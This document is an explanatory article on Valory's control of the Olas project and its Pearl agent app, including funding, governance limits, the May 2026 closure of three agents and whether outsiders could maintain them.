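Valory is a sizeable company for a project as small as Olas, though it calls itself a "core contributor", which suggests one participant among several. Its home page, *Architecting Autonomy*, listed 34 people in mid-2024. In May 2025, Valory said it had more than 30 staff in 16 countries, in a press release that CoinChapter carried as *Valory, AI Agent Pioneers, Announce C-Suite Shuffle*. A later, undated copy of the home page lists 25 people.

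In February 2025, Olas (2025) announced that its core contributor had raised $13.8 million in a round led by 1kx, a crypto investment firm. Tioga Capital, Sigil Fund, Zee Prime Capital and two investment DAOs also took part. The amount raised was more than the value of all OLAS in existence in July 2026, about $12.6 million. The announcement does not name Valory, and SiliconANGLE's *Olas raises $13.8M to launch decentralized app store for AI agents* (2025) treats Olas itself as the recipient. The recipient matters because veOLAS holders can vote on how to spend the DAO's money but not Valory's. Olas did not say whether the investors got shares in Valory, OLAS tokens or both.

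Valory has twice announced steps that might have loosened its hold on the project. In April 2024, it published plans for a foundation to support open-source development of co-owned AI. A foundation could have taken over the code accounts and trademarks from Valory, which is a company with investors. It is unclear whether Valory intended that, and there is no sign that it set the foundation up. In May 2025, Valory's co-founder and chief product officer, who goes by Oaksprout the Tan, stepped back to join what CoinChapter's press release calls "ecosystem builders driving decentralization". Valory did not explain what that work would involve, and its results are unknown.

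### Who controls what

Under its *Pearl Terms*, Valory develops and maintains Pearl, owns Pearl's website, and owns or licenses the brand. It may also cut off users who break the terms. Pearl's code is in Valory's GitHub account, according to the *Pearl* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The same account holds the governance code.

It is less clear who controls the official Olas account on X, formerly Twitter. The Olas timeline for 2023 describes Contribute, the service that awards points to community members, as a way to decentralize the DAO's operations, including that account. The Olas governance guide lists approving tweets among the uses of veOLAS.

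| | Who controls it | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol contracts | veOLAS holders, through binding votes; the community multisig, for a short list of actions | Who the multisig's signers are |
| Emissions | veOLAS holders | How they split their votes in 2025 and 2026 |
| Main code repositories | Valory | Whether anyone outside Valory can approve changes |
| Pearl and its website | Valory | Whether outside developers have any say over how Pearl offers their agents |
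| Olas website | Unclear | Who runs it; Valory's notice about the closure appeared there as a "guest post" |
| Official Olas X account | veOLAS holders approve some posts | Who holds the password, and which posts need approval |

### The closure of three agents

Pearl came out of testing on November 4, 2025. The main promise of version 1 was self-custody, meaning users hold the keys to their agents' wallets and nobody else can spend the money. Olas called it the start of a movement in which agents are "owned by users themselves". The launch came soon after an outage at Amazon's cloud service, and a press release on Zawya described Pearl as a foundation that "continues to operate even when centralized systems fail". In the same release, Minarsch warned that people who rely on centralized systems can lose their data and work because of someone else's decision or mistake.

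Polystrat, the agent that bets on Polymarket, joined Pearl in February 2026. By early April it had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets, according to Olas' *Q1 2026* (2026), which also reported record growth in Pearl's agents.

A month later, Valory announced in Olas' *A short update on Pearl* (2026) that users could no longer create new Polystrat, Optimus or Agents.fun agents "for now". Optimus manages crypto investments, and Agents.fun runs social media influencers. Omenstrat, which bets on the smaller prediction market Omen, stayed open to everyone. Valory did not mention PettBro, an outside company's agent that looks after a virtual pet, so it is unclear whether new users could still get it.

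Valory cited low demand as its reason for closing Optimus and Agents.fun but gave no figures. Optimus had joined Pearl less than a year earlier, according to Olas' *Q2 2025* (2025), and Agents.fun had relaunched with more features in the last quarter of 2025, according to Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025).

Polystrat closed to new agents because Polymarket changed the wallets it accepts. Pearl gives each agent a Safe, a common type of wallet run by a smart contract. In May 2026, Polymarket began requiring new customers who trade through software to use its own Deposit Wallet instead, according to an independent developer's notes, Polygolem's *Deposit Wallets (POLY_1271)*. Older accounts seem to have kept their wallets, since Polymarket still documents Safes and says an account's wallet type depends on when and how the owner created it. This would explain why existing Polystrat agents could continue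 while new ones could not start.

Valory said that supporting the new wallets to the same standard of security and ease of use would take a "fundamental rewrite" of Pearl and Polystrat. So the obstacle was the work required, which Valory chose not to take on for now. The new wallets do not obviously rule out self-custody. According to Polymarket, owners keep control of their wallets and can give a second key limited, temporary permission to trade, which seems well suited to an agent.

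However, they tie the owner more closely to Polymarket. Since an upgrade on June 29, 2026, Polymarket has been able to change the code of newly created wallets centrally. An owner can opt out by pausing the wallet and waiting out a delay, but then receives no security fixes. The upgrade does not explain Valory's decision, which came nearly two months earlier, but anyone who rebuilds Polystrat now will have to deal with the change.

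### What existing owners kept and what they lost

Existing owners kept their wallets, their money and an agent that still ran. They could still read and copy the code and get answers from Valory's help center.

Valory said Optimus and Agents.fun would get no further updates in their current form, and it warned Polystrat owners to expect more disruption as Polymarket kept changing. Staking rewards for all three agents would last only until the OLAS already in their staking contracts ran out. Owners also couldn't add a second agent of the same type, although the Olas update a month earlier had advertised that Pearl users could run as many agents as they liked.

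Losing access to Polymarket would be worse than any of these. Placing bets is a Polystrat agent's only function, so without access it would be useless even if its wallet were safe. In an interview with crypto.news before the closure, Minarsch described Polystrat as just like a user of Polymarket. Users have to accept the platform's rules or leave, and owning the agent doesn't change that.

### Whether token holders had a say

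Valory described the closure as its own "conscious decision" and mentioned no DAO vote or informal consultation with token holders. It did not need a vote, since veOLAS votes do not bind the company.

Valory told users that Omenstrat "will see further staking incentives added", but under its own Pearl Terms, the Olas DAO, not Valory, governs the issuing of OLAS. Valory could still have been confident of keeping its promise, since veOLAS holders may already have been backing Omenstrat's contracts. It might also have had enough veOLAS to get a contract over the 0.5% minimum alone, though how much of its original OLAS allocation it still owns or has locked is unknown. Or it could have paid the rewards from its own tokens, as a sponsor.

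Valory also announced when it expected Polystrat's staking rewards to end, but the staking contract could keep receiving OLAS after that date if veOLAS holders kept voting for it. Here too, Valory was either predicting how holders would vote or relying on votes that it or its allies controlled. It is unclear which, or how holders voted afterwards.

### Pearl after the closure

Valory acknowledged that the episode was awkward for a product built on ownership. It wrote in the Olas notice that an agent you own "should be able to control its destiny", and that this "externally imposed change" challenged its vision. That description fits Polystrat, but Valory itself chose to close Optimus and Agents.fun because too few people were using them. The company promised "updated thinking soon" but does not appear to have followed up by December 2026.

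Nine days after the notice, Olas' *An agent to build user-centric agents* (2026) presented a new way of developing Pearl without mentioning the closure. An AI system called the Pearl Success Agent reads users' messages, drafts replies and passes on requests for new features. When one user worried about losing access to an old computer, Valory responded within days by releasing a new way to recover a Pearl setup. Staff still approve each reply and review each change to the code. They and the agent follow a written "constitution" for Pearl, which Valory maintains and which is separate from the DAO's.

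Olas describes this as turning "co-owners" into "co-creators". It may well make Pearl better, since users benefit when a company answers complaints in days rather than months. But users are making suggestions to a company, as they might with any other app. The announcement describes no way for users or token holders to vote on Pearl's constitution or overrule Valory's decisions to drop agents.

In August 2026, Olas launched a test version of Pearl Connect, which gives a crypto wallet to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop. As Lagonsin reported in *Olas launches Pearl Connect for Claude coding agents* (2026), a user can research a bet, buy a probability estimate from a specialized agent and prepare the transaction without leaving Claude. Pearl Connect works on Gnosis and on Polygon, the blockchain that Polymarket uses, so it may have restored some access to Polymarket for new users.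 Lagonsin also describes Polystrat as trading continuously, but that could refer to agents that people already owned, so it is unclear whether new users can create Polystrat agents again.

Pearl Connect also changes what users own. They own the wallet, but the agent that operates it is Claude, which they rent from one of the large AI companies Pearl was meant to compete with.

### How many people use Olas agents

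Olas publishes plenty of statistics, but few of them count people. The main ones come from its timeline and announcements:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 731 | Participants who had staked through Pearl |
| End of 2024 | 500 | Agents active per day, a record at the time |
| March 31, 2025 | 599 | Agents active per day, across nine blockchains |
| May 2025 | Over 600 | Agents active per day |
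| November 2025 | "Thousands" | Users who ran agents during Pearl's 18 months of testing |

In April 2026, Olas reported all-time highs for Pearl. No later count of owners seems to exist, so the number of people affected by the May closure is unknown.

The 731 participants are the closest thing to a count of owners, though one person could have staked from several accounts. According to the Olas timeline, they had staked 15,250 OLAS through Pearl, an average of about 21 each. At that point, the consumer app accounted for only 0.6% of the 2.63 million OLAS staked across the network.

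The number of daily active agents doesn't show how many people own them, because one person may run many agents. Transaction counts are an even less direct measure of ownership. In February 2025, Olas agents were making more than 700,000 transactions a month with around 600 agents active each day, or over 1,000 a month per agent. Polystrat's 14,700 trades could likewise have come from a few dozen agents that traded often or hundreds that traded rarely.

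Staking makes the numbers harder to interpret because it pays for activity. Olas credits staking as a key reason for the growth in daily active agents. Some owners probably want what the agent does, and others want the reward. The closure offered a way to test this, since people who kept running Optimus after its staking rewards ended would be doing so because they found it useful. Nobody seems to have published how many did.

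### Whether others could maintain the agents

Valory's strongest defence is that its code is open. Anyone who wants Optimus to continue can copy the code, improve it and offer it to others. Most open-source projects depend heavily on one company or a few programmers, and people still find them worth using, partly because somebody else can take over if the lead developer loses interest. By this standard, Valory did nothing wrong in dropping two agents that few people used, since a small company can't maintain everything forever.

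This defence holds up fairly well legally and technically. Pearl's code has an Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Developer instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms mention a setting that enables each agent, so a programmer could probably build a copy of Pearl that still offered Optimus to new users. The copy would need a different name because the license does not cover Valory's trademarks. Polystrat would take much more work because its wallets would also have to change. But Polygolem's developer built trading software around Polymarket's new wallets, which suggests an outsider could do it.

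No outside team seems to have taken over any of the three closed agents. By late May 2026, GitHub users had made 19 copies, or forks, of Pearl's code. Programmers often fork code just to suggest a change to the original, so the number does not show that a rival version exists.

Outside teams have built new agents for Olas, mostly with its encouragement. The Olas Accelerator, announced alongside Valory's funding round, offered developers up to $100,000 each plus OLAS to build for Pearl. It had accepted four teams from more than 40 applicants by the end of March 2025, and it accepted another five in the next quarter. The program's first agent, PettBro, reached Pearl in the last quarter of 2025. The other teams may have taken longer, changed plans or released their work elsewhere.

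PettBro shows that Pearl can offer an agent that Valory neither built nor controls, but it has the same weakness as Polystrat. Under the Pearl Terms, it exists to play a game that Pett.ai runs on its own servers and can change at any time. If Pett.ai shut the game down, PettBro's owners would still have the agent, but it would have no pet to look after.

An outside team would also need a reason to do the work. Optimus and Agents.fun had few users, and developers no longer earn OLAS bonuses. There is no sign that, after the closure, token holders offered treasury money to a team or directed more staking rewards to the agents. The owners could pay for repairs, but a few hundred people who each staked about 21 OLAS are unlikely to raise enough to rewrite the app. Valory decided against rewriting it even with $13.8 million from investors.
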